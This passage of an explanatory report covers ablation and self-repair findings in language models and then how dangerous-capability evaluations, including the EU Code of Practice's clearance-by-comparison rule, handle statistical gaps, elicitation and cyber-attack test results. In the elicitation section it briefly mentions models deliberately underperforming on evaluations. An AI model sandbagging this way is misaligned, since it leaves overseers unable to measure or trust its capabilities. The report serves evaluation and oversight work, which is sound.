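At λ = 1, the neuron behaves as it does in the intact model. At λ = 0, it has the same value for both statements and so carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1, it has the value it would have on the partner statement.

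Any ablation puts the neuron somewhere on this scale, but usually not where the researcher intended. Suppose the neuron's activity is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 5. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero means 5 + 3λ = 0, a dose of −1.67. This reverses the signal, so the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. For the false statement, zero is a dose of +1.67, which strengthens the correct signal, so the ablation doesn't remove the signal in either case.

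Setting the neuron to its average activity is better but not reliable. If that average is also 5, this pair gets a dose of 0. Another pair with activities of 6.5 and 5.5 has a midpoint of 6, so setting the neuron to 5 means 6 + 0.5λ = 5, a dose of −2. When the two activities are close together, even a small error in the chosen value produces a large dose.

### The linear law

The researchers then measured how later directions in the network responded. A direction here is a single neuron, or one component of what an attention head or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. To measure its contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activity with the value it would have on the partner statement and recorded how much of the right verdict's lead disappeared. They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1,

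contribution = own + γλ

The first parameter, "own", is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The second, γ, measures how much the direction's contribution depends on the core's signal. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the signal weakens.

A Qwen neuron shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. Its fitted values were −1.79 for own and −1.16 for γ:

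| Core's state | Dose | Neuron's contribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −2.95 |
| No signal | 0 | −1.79 |
| Reversed | −1 | −0.63 |

The neuron pushes against the correct verdict at all three doses. Ablating the core's signal weakens that push, raising the neuron's contribution by 1.16 logits, which a researcher might mistake for self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to select 81 later directions that promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, without first looking at the directions' effects. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a γ reliably different from zero, the researchers' criterion for following the law. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

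Their main evidence that nothing switches on is the shape of the response. A dormant backup should stay at its resting level until the core's signal has fallen far enough, then rise, but straight lines fitted the responses fairly well. They fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at doses of ½ and −½. The median error was 9 per cent of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation in each model. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might have fitted equally well. Most of the lines also stop fitting beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off.

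The count of 68 overstates how well the law fits, since a slope can differ from zero even when a straight line fits badly. In the simplest version of the fit, the line explained only 7 per cent of the variation for one of the 68. Allowing true and false statements to have different values of own improved the fits, and the line then explained 82 to 91 per cent of the variation for the median direction in each model.

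γ tended to be larger for later directions whose weights for reading the residual stream more closely matched the core's output (rank correlation 0.73). This gives some further support to the idea that the response came from a fixed connection. But the match was about as strongly related to how much the direction contributed in the intact model, so it is not specific evidence about repair.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the three directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict the much larger figure from Rushing and Nanda, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value from another statement may not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters when a researcher deletes a part.

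### Whether the law rules out spare parts

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed the law, all of them counterweights. They conclude that what earlier researchers saw as backup was the release of an existing connection.

It is easy to read too much into that conclusion, because the same law can describe both a spare and a brake. In the earlier example, the spare contributed nothing while the head was intact and 1.4 logits once the head's signal was gone, so own is 1.4 and γ is −1.4. The brake went from −1.4 to 0, so own is 0 and γ is again −1.4. Both are counterweights, but they differ in own, which shows whether the second part can support the right answer without the first.

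The backups in GPT-2 Small already contributed 0.57 logits before the ablation and more afterwards, which fits a counterweight whose own contribution is positive. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which is compatible with a gradual response. If the response is gradual, "nothing switches on" describes it fairly, but the model still has heads that can replace much of what the name movers contributed.

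On the true/false task, by contrast, most of the 52 counterweights had a negative own value, including nearly all of the strongest. They still pushed against the correct verdict when the core carried no signal, which makes them brakes. A few resembled spares, such as one Mistral direction whose fitted contribution rose from 0.22 logits in the intact model to 0.30 without the signal.

Other evidence also points to a mixture. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the favoured name and suppressed it less after the removal. Another 0.51 came from the net response of the remaining heads and MLP layers, and the rest came from normalisation.

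So far, the dose account has been tested only on the name task in GPT-2 Small and, in four models of similar size, on one true/false task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose directions linked to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. The core also accounted for only about half of the verdict's lead. These results don't show how a model would respond to an ablation while writing a program or solving a problem in many steps.

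### Whether redundancy grows with size

Evidence from one task suggests that a larger model doesn't have more spares than a smaller one, even though it has more heads and neurons. If it did, single ablations would understate the role of its parts by more than they would in a smaller model, as in the opening example.

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the name task. All six chose the right name over the wrong one at least 99 per cent of the time. Removing the same number of heads from each would have removed different amounts of support for the answer, so the researchers removed heads until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits:

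| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss in the right name's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 (a gain) |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 (a gain) |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 (a gain) |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 |

These heads contributed similar amounts in all six models, but a researcher who looked at the last column alone would conclude that only the three larger models depend on them.

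The smaller models had more suppression that could be lifted. Before any ablation, the suppressing heads held back the right name by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The net response of other heads was also weaker in the larger models, offsetting about 80 per cent of the remaining loss in the smallest model and about 9 per cent in the largest.

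More heads took part in the response in the largest model, though their combined effect was smaller. One head supplied at least 90 per cent of the helpful response in the 1-billion model, while 34 heads together supplied that share in the 12-billion model. Preventing those 34 from responding caused a loss of about 0.30 logits, yet the net response of all the heads was only 0.07. Some heads may have cancelled out the help from others, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

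These results are about self-repair, which can happen without redundancy. The output can recover because a component that was suppressing it now suppresses it less, with no duplicate involved. The researchers also counted the heads that retrieve names and found 98 in the smallest model and 389 in the largest, about a quarter of all heads in both. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models used more parts for the same tasks. The work therefore seems to be spread over more heads in larger models, but that doesn't mean any of them is a backup. If each of the 389 heads contributes a little, removing one has little effect even if nothing replaces it.

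Studies of network width and of layer removal leave the question open. In the simplified setting of Huang and colleagues, a wider network uses the added space for new features, because a second copy of a feature would not reduce its loss. Real networks evidently do contain some duplication, so that setting leaves out whatever causes it. On layer removal, McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study of image classifiers in which layers often did not depend on one another. Such a network may still work after a layer is removed, but so would one in which the layer had contributed little.

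The decline in repair with size could also be specific to these experiments. Each Pythia size had one training run, and when the researchers removed half of all the heads at random, repair did not change steadily with size. All the models could already do the task, so the results don't show how much redundancy supports the harder abilities that separate large models from small ones. They also don't show what happens in models far above 12 billion parameters.

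### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to report direct and total effects together. A researcher can calculate every head's direct effect from a run of the intact model, so this adds little to the compute that ablation needs. A head with a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.6 then stands out as one to investigate. But this comparison will not reveal a backup for a head that affects the output only through later heads, because such a head has no direct effect.

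As further precautions, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation and not replacing outputs with zeros. Holding the factor fixed removes only one source of apparent repair. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, the documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, so normalisation was not why they looked like backups.

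Graded doses can show whether a response is gradual and whether a later part supports the answer by itself. The computation required grows with the number of doses and later parts, but is manageable for a few dozen parts. The method also needs a matched partner for every input to define "no signal", which is harder to provide. Partners are easy to find for true and false statements, but it is unclear what the partner of a request to write a working program would be.

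Joint ablation deals with redundancy most directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly:

| Model | Heads | Pairs of heads | Sets of three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,128 | 17,296 |
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 1,036,080 | 496,627,680 |

The researcher has to test each combination of heads on many prompts. Testing every pair in the largest Pythia model takes about 900 times as many ablations as in the smallest. Testing pairs may also not be enough, because if any one of three heads is sufficient for the task, removing two won't reduce performance.

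Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads gone, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Starting from the three name movers in GPT-2 Small leaves 141 candidates and takes 284 evaluations, including two shared by all the candidates. A randomly chosen documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. For the best method that used only the intact model, the figure was 67 per cent.

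They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part until something removes the part it backs up, so single ablations cannot find it, however carefully they are done. Their method requires the researcher to know the main heads already. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the backups no better than chance. It was also less accurate outside the documented circuit. Across twelve tests, the correlation between its rankings and the repair each head provided was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

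Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit among parts without requiring a list of main heads. The researcher removes the parts one by one, records how much each removal lowers performance, and averages each part's drop over all possible orders. In the opening example, removing A first changes nothing and removing B next lowers performance by 80 points, while the opposite order reverses these results. Each head therefore gets 40 points, compared with 80 for the smaller model's single head.

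With more than a few parts, the researcher can test only a sample of the orders. A single order for Pythia-12B takes 1,440 ablations, so a thousand orders would take 1.44 million, more than testing every pair. For much of each order, the model is also missing hundreds of heads and may be unable to do anything. The average also doesn't show whether two heads duplicate each other, which is what the researcher most wants to know. Two heads that each supply 40 points independently get the same values as two heads that can replace each other.

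None of these methods corrects for unequal search effort. If a researcher searches thoroughly for backups in the larger model but removes heads from the smaller one only one at a time, a difference in how the two models depend on their parts may come from the search. Running the same number of ablations on both models does not make the search equal, because that number covers a much smaller share of the larger model's possible combinations of heads. A fairer comparison would keep removing heads from each model until the ability fails, and would remove random heads with a similar total direct effect as a control.

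## How a measured gap is used in dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a powerful model, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its part on the most advanced models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Developers can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed.

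If the new model does noticeably better than the one already assessed, the gap can trigger a full evaluation. If it does no better, the developer may skip some of the testing. A needless evaluation wastes a few weeks of work, but wrongly skipping one puts a dangerous model on the market without proper tests. Suppose releasing a dangerous model untested would do 1,000 times as much damage as a needless evaluation, and that the evaluation would reliably catch the danger. The developer should then evaluate whenever the chance that the new model is materially more dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,000.

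The two uses differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a new model scores 4 points higher than an already assessed model on 200 questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 points lower to 10 points higher. A developer who evaluates a new model only if it is significantly better would skip this one, because the interval includes zero. But a developer who exempts a new model only if it is shown to be at most 1 point better would evaluate it, because the interval extends above 1 point.

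### Triggers for a new evaluation

Early company policies tied new evaluations to increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy formerly required a new assessment after a fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase.

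How much a model can gain between two evaluations depends on the skill. Of the curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted, the one for subtraction was steep and the one for unscrambling words much more gradual. If a dangerous skill stood at 10 per cent at the last evaluation and followed one of these curves, the next evaluation would find:

| Increase that triggers an evaluation | Skill that rises like subtraction | Skill that rises like unscrambling |
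|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 38% | 17% |
| Fourfold | 77% | 27% |
| Sixfold | 90% | 34% |

If models are evaluated only after each sixfold increase in compute, almost the whole rise of a fast-growing skill could happen between evaluations. Evaluating after each doubling would detect the rise earlier, but it requires six evaluations over a hundredfold increase in compute instead of two.

Compute also doesn't account for changes that developers make after the main training, such as giving a model new tools. Anthropic's former policy therefore also called for evaluation after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, and Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

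Newer policies rely more on judgement. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and Risk Reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models whose capabilities rise unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for reassessing a later version of a released model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. These rules cover more kinds of change than a rule based on a multiple of compute, but each company decides what counts as "material" or "unexpected".

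The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation organisation METR wrote for an imaginary developer, combines the two approaches. The developer runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools, and when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks. If there is a material change, the developer then runs a full assessment.

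The Code also provides for lighter tests during development. Each company chooses and must justify the trigger points for these tests, which need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. This is sensible if the company treats an unclear result as a reason to test further rather than as a pass.

Comparison can also lead a developer to treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken precautions with a model because it might have reached their thresholds for biological risk. METR's imaginary developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has reached the developer's own threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. Under this presumption, a small or inconclusive gap between a new model and those earlier models is a reason for more safeguards.

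### How the EU Code clears a model by comparison

The Code applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Companies that sign it must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a safe reference model. This provision applies to one risk at a time, so the same model might qualify for cyber attack but not for biological weapons.

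In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose of measuring the gap with an example. He imagines a company that trains Anthropic's large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them.

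A safe reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The company must have found the model's risks acceptable and sent a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without that assessment. In either case, the company must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

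The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models to use them as references. To use another company's model, it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. This requirement rules out most competitors' models, and it also avoids some of the problems of comparing evaluations across companies. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that biological evaluations are hard to compare in this way because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

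To clear the new model, the company must establish three things:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, all the new model's scores are no higher than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
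- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

A new model can match the reference model on every benchmark and still fail the safety comparison. For example, GovAI notes that programmes giving trusted users special access may materially change a model's biological risk. If the company offers the new model through such a programme with fewer safeguards, equal scores do not make it similarly safe.

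Clearance removes several duties:

| Duty | Normal rule | Rule for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation of the risk | Required unless the company cannot find qualified evaluators | Not required |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| New report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
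| Published summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The company must still send the AI Office a report before release and justify its choice of reference and its claim of similarity. The Code refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment as well as exemptions, but it doesn't list which of the company's own tests may be smaller. METR's example policy does specify lighter evaluations, which check whether the model remains within the established limits, and continued monitoring for unexpected behaviour.

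A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it had skipped. If Sonnet and Haiku both depended on Opus, the loss would affect both. Six months is a long time to leave a possibly dangerous model on the market with reduced testing, but another rule may require action sooner. The Code's grounds for updating a report within a reasonable time include a serious incident involving a similar model, and safe reference models count as similar models.

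It is unclear whether any company has used Appendix 2. A company that relied on it would have to tell the AI Office but could leave the report unpublished. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's outline of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. An accurate outline need not reveal whether the company has cleared a particular model by comparing it with another model.

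### Comparison with what is already available

Appendix 2 compares a new model with one whose risks the company considers acceptable. A different argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It holds that a new model adds little danger because similar models are already available. A company can use this argument to justify releasing a dangerous model after a competitor has released one, and other companies could then cite that release to justify their own.

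Some company policies contain clauses based on marginal risk. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

The Code's security rules include an exemption based on a similar argument about theft. A company need not protect a model under these rules if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption has no allowance for a negligible margin, and a model that equals the downloadable one does not qualify.

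### Showing that a score is no higher

Appendix 2 attaches no number to "negligible". Suppose a company takes it to mean 1 percentage point, so that it has to show that the new model is at most 1 point better than the reference. Both models answer the same 200 questions and get the same score, but on 20 per cent of the questions only one of them is right. With the paired standard error, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is

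0 ± 1.96 × √(0.20/200) ≈ 0 ± 6.2 points

Identical scores are therefore compatible with a new model that is really 6 points better. To narrow the interval to 1 point either way, the company needs

n = 0.20 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 7,700 questions

Even 7,700 questions are enough only if the new model happens to score no higher than the reference. If the two models are truly equal, this happens about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the company has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which roughly doubles the number:

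| Largest advantage to rule out | Questions for an interval that wide either way | Questions for an 80% chance of clearing an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | 15,700 |

Tests of dangerous capabilities can be much smaller than this. ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests on which Mythos Preview led, has 898 tasks. At the same rate of disagreement, the interval would be about 3 points either way.

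The company could make its task much easier by reporting only that the difference was not statistically significant. Suppose the new model is truly 4 points better, with the same 20 per cent of discordant inputs. A test of 200 questions would fail to find a significant difference about three times in four, and a test of 50 about nine times in ten. A test of 2,000 would almost always find one. If a non-significant result were enough for clearance, a company could improve its chance of clearing a riskier model by running a smaller test.

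Requiring the upper end of the interval to fall below a stated limit reverses this incentive, because a company then benefits from asking more questions. Statisticians use the same kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, though here the aim is to show that a new model is not much more capable. Appendix 2 does not prescribe a particular test, but it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. The Code also lists large samples and statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, among the signs of a sound evaluation. A small test that finds no significant difference fits these requirements badly.

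Comparing a clearly weaker model takes far fewer questions. Suppose that, on 200 questions, only the new model is right on 5 per cent and only the reference model is right on 25 per cent. The new model then scores 20 points lower, with an interval of about 7 points either way, so even the upper end is 13 points below the reference. Appendix 2 is therefore most practical for the case Campos describes, a large model and its much smaller siblings, and least practical for a successor of nearly equal ability, where a quick comparison would save the most work.

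The requirement covers all the relevant benchmarks, which makes clearance harder still. If two models are equally good and a company runs ten independent benchmarks, each with an 80 per cent chance of a clear result, all ten will be clear only 11 per cent of the time. Using fewer benchmarks would improve the company's chances but might leave out the one that would have revealed a new danger. Pooling questions from several benchmarks narrows the interval for the average, but a large gain on one could be hidden by small losses on the others.

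Small permitted increases could also add up. If each new model could be 1 point better than the last and then serve as the next reference, the fifth could be 5 points better than the model that was assessed. The Code seems to prevent this. Unless it predates the Code, a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the rule on lost references treats a model cleared by comparison as having skipped parts of that assessment.

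None of these calculations converts a benchmark score into an amount of risk. A 1-point increase could come from questions an attacker could answer with a web search, or from questions about the one step that had stopped most attackers. METR warns that benchmark scores have no clear mapping to the capacity for real-world harm. A company that chooses 1 point as its limit therefore has to explain why 1 point is harmless for that benchmark.

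### Why the new model needs the most careful elicitation

Adding questions reduces sampling error but does not correct poor elicitation. Suppose both models would score 40 per cent with good prompts and tools, but the company uses settings refined on the reference model and the new model scores only 30. With 7,700 questions, the company would estimate the new model's disadvantage at 10 points, accurate to about 1 point under those settings, even though the models are equally capable. The same result could just as easily occur if the new model were more capable.

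If a company tests the reference model less thoroughly than the new one, the new model looks more capable by comparison, and the likely result is an unnecessary evaluation. Testing the new model less thoroughly is a different problem, because the company may then clear a model that is more dangerous than the reference. A company in a hurry to release has little reason to look hard for the new model's best performance, so an outside check is most useful for that model. But the exemption from external evaluation removes this check for the models that a company clears by comparison.

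Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets a minimum standard for elicitation. A company must use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately does badly. It must at least match the effort of the people who might misuse the model, and test the model with the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use. The listed methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, additional software and more computation per answer. These requirements also apply to the benchmarks for clearance, even "light-weight" ones with few tasks, because Appendix 2 requires companies to run them under the same measure as full evaluations.

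The result of a comparison can change when evaluators match the effort of likely attackers. Attackers can often make hundreds of attempts, so a single attempt per task would understate both models' capabilities, perhaps unequally. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been the new model in a comparison, its original score on Anthropic's Firefox test would have made it look safer than it was.

A company can make a related error by comparing versions with different safeguards. Comparisons under the Code are between single versions of models, and one model may exist with and without safety training. If the company compares a new version that refuses most hacking requests with an older one that rarely refuses, the scores will partly measure refusals. An attacker who found a way around the new safeguards could still use the underlying capability. Testing both models with as few safeguards as possible, then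 testing the safeguards separately, avoids confusing refusals with a lack of capability.

### Who has to prove it

Under Appendix 2, the company has to show that the new model is no more dangerous. It writes the justification and must allow for its own uncertainty. But it also chooses the benchmarks, how large a difference counts as negligible, and the width of the safety margin. Two companies could reach different conclusions from the same results if one permitted a 1-point advantage and the other permitted 5 points.

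The Commission has had power to enforce the EU's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She argues that this access is necessary but not enough, because companies still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

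The choice of when to stop testing can affect a comparison even when every answer is marked correctly. If a company checks the interval after each batch of questions and stops as soon as the upper end falls below its limit, each check gives a more capable model another chance to pass by luck. The overall error rate is then higher than the 95 per cent interval implies. If the company stated its limit, number of questions and stopping rule before testing, the AI Office could tell whether it had kept to them. The Office could also question a limit of 5 points before anyone knew which models would pass.

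Requiring the company to prove similarity is fair when it wants an exemption, because it has the model and can run more tests. Requiring the same proof before every small update would be less reasonable. A company that fixes a minor fault each week could not run 15,700 questions on every dangerous capability each time. Tests that need few resources, run at frequent trigger points, suit such updates better. Proof of similarity should be required only when the company wants to omit part of a full evaluation.

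### What ten attempts at a network attack can establish

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also measured the gap itself, using a simulated computer network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

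Three complete attacks are enough to establish that Mythos Preview can do the task under the institute's conditions. They don't establish how often. These are the 95 per cent intervals for the true success rate after ten attempts:

| Attempts that succeed | Possible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

The later checkpoint succeeded twice as often, but this could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test gives a 37 per cent probability of a difference at least this large if both checkpoints had the same success rate. An approximate interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need about 40 attempts by each checkpoint for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

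A jump from 3 to 6 successes out of 10 is a good reason to test the later checkpoint further, because the true improvement could be very large. The same result is useless as evidence for clearing that checkpoint. A score of 3 out of 10 for both checkpoints would have been useless for this too, because their true success rates could still have differed by around 35 percentage points in either direction.

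The comparison with Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because its figure is an average number of steps. An average of 16 out of 32 could mean that every attempt stopped halfway, or that half finished and half failed at the first step. A model that fails early also never reaches the later steps, so the steps are not separate tests and ten attempts provide only ten observations.

The underlying difference between the models could be small. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that succeeds at each step 95.3 per cent of the time would complete 16 steps on average. A success rate of 30 per cent for the whole attack requires 96.3 per cent per step, and a rate of 60 per cent requires 98.4 per cent. On these assumptions, the model that averages 16 steps would still complete the whole attack in about 22 per cent of its attempts, and it would differ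 from the others in reliability.

Some steps in a real attack are much harder than others, and repeated failure at the same step would suggest a specific weakness. To find out what the weaker model lacks, an evaluator therefore needs to know where each attempt stopped. An evaluator also needs this information to judge the weaker model safe by comparing it with a stronger one, because a single hint from a human expert could get a model past one difficult step.

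### Whether finer comparisons affect release decisions

The Code's benchmark condition compares average scores, not individual questions. Suppose a new model and the reference model each answer 100 of 200 questions correctly, but each answers 20 that the other gets wrong. The new model meets the condition because the averages are equal. But the averages would not show the most important result if the new model's 20 included a step in making a weapon that the reference model could not complete.

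Such a success might be a difference that could foreseeably increase the risk, but it would matter under Appendix 2 only if the company knew about it. A company that calculates only averages may not know. The random samples that companies must include in their reports are unlikely to supply this information. The minimum is five per evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five random questions out of 200 would miss all 20 of the new successes 59 per cent of the time.

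The company could report both models' results on every question with almost no extra work, since it has already run the tests. Repeating the questions that only the new model got right would then separate real gains from luck, and experts could judge whether any of those gains removes an obstacle to causing harm. Neither the Code's conditions for clearance nor METR's example version requires this question-by-question comparison.

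The Code also does not require a company to compare the models' internals, or to find out whether the new model computes anything that the reference model does not. Evaluators could make such comparisons, because the Code provides for evaluation teams to have access to a model's internal activity, gradients and logits where appropriate.

Internal methods are better suited to prompting further tests than to ruling out dangerous capabilities. If a crosscoder finds a feature related to hacking in only the new model, the developer can run more hacking tests. The developer learns much less from finding no such feature, because crosscoders can miss real differences.
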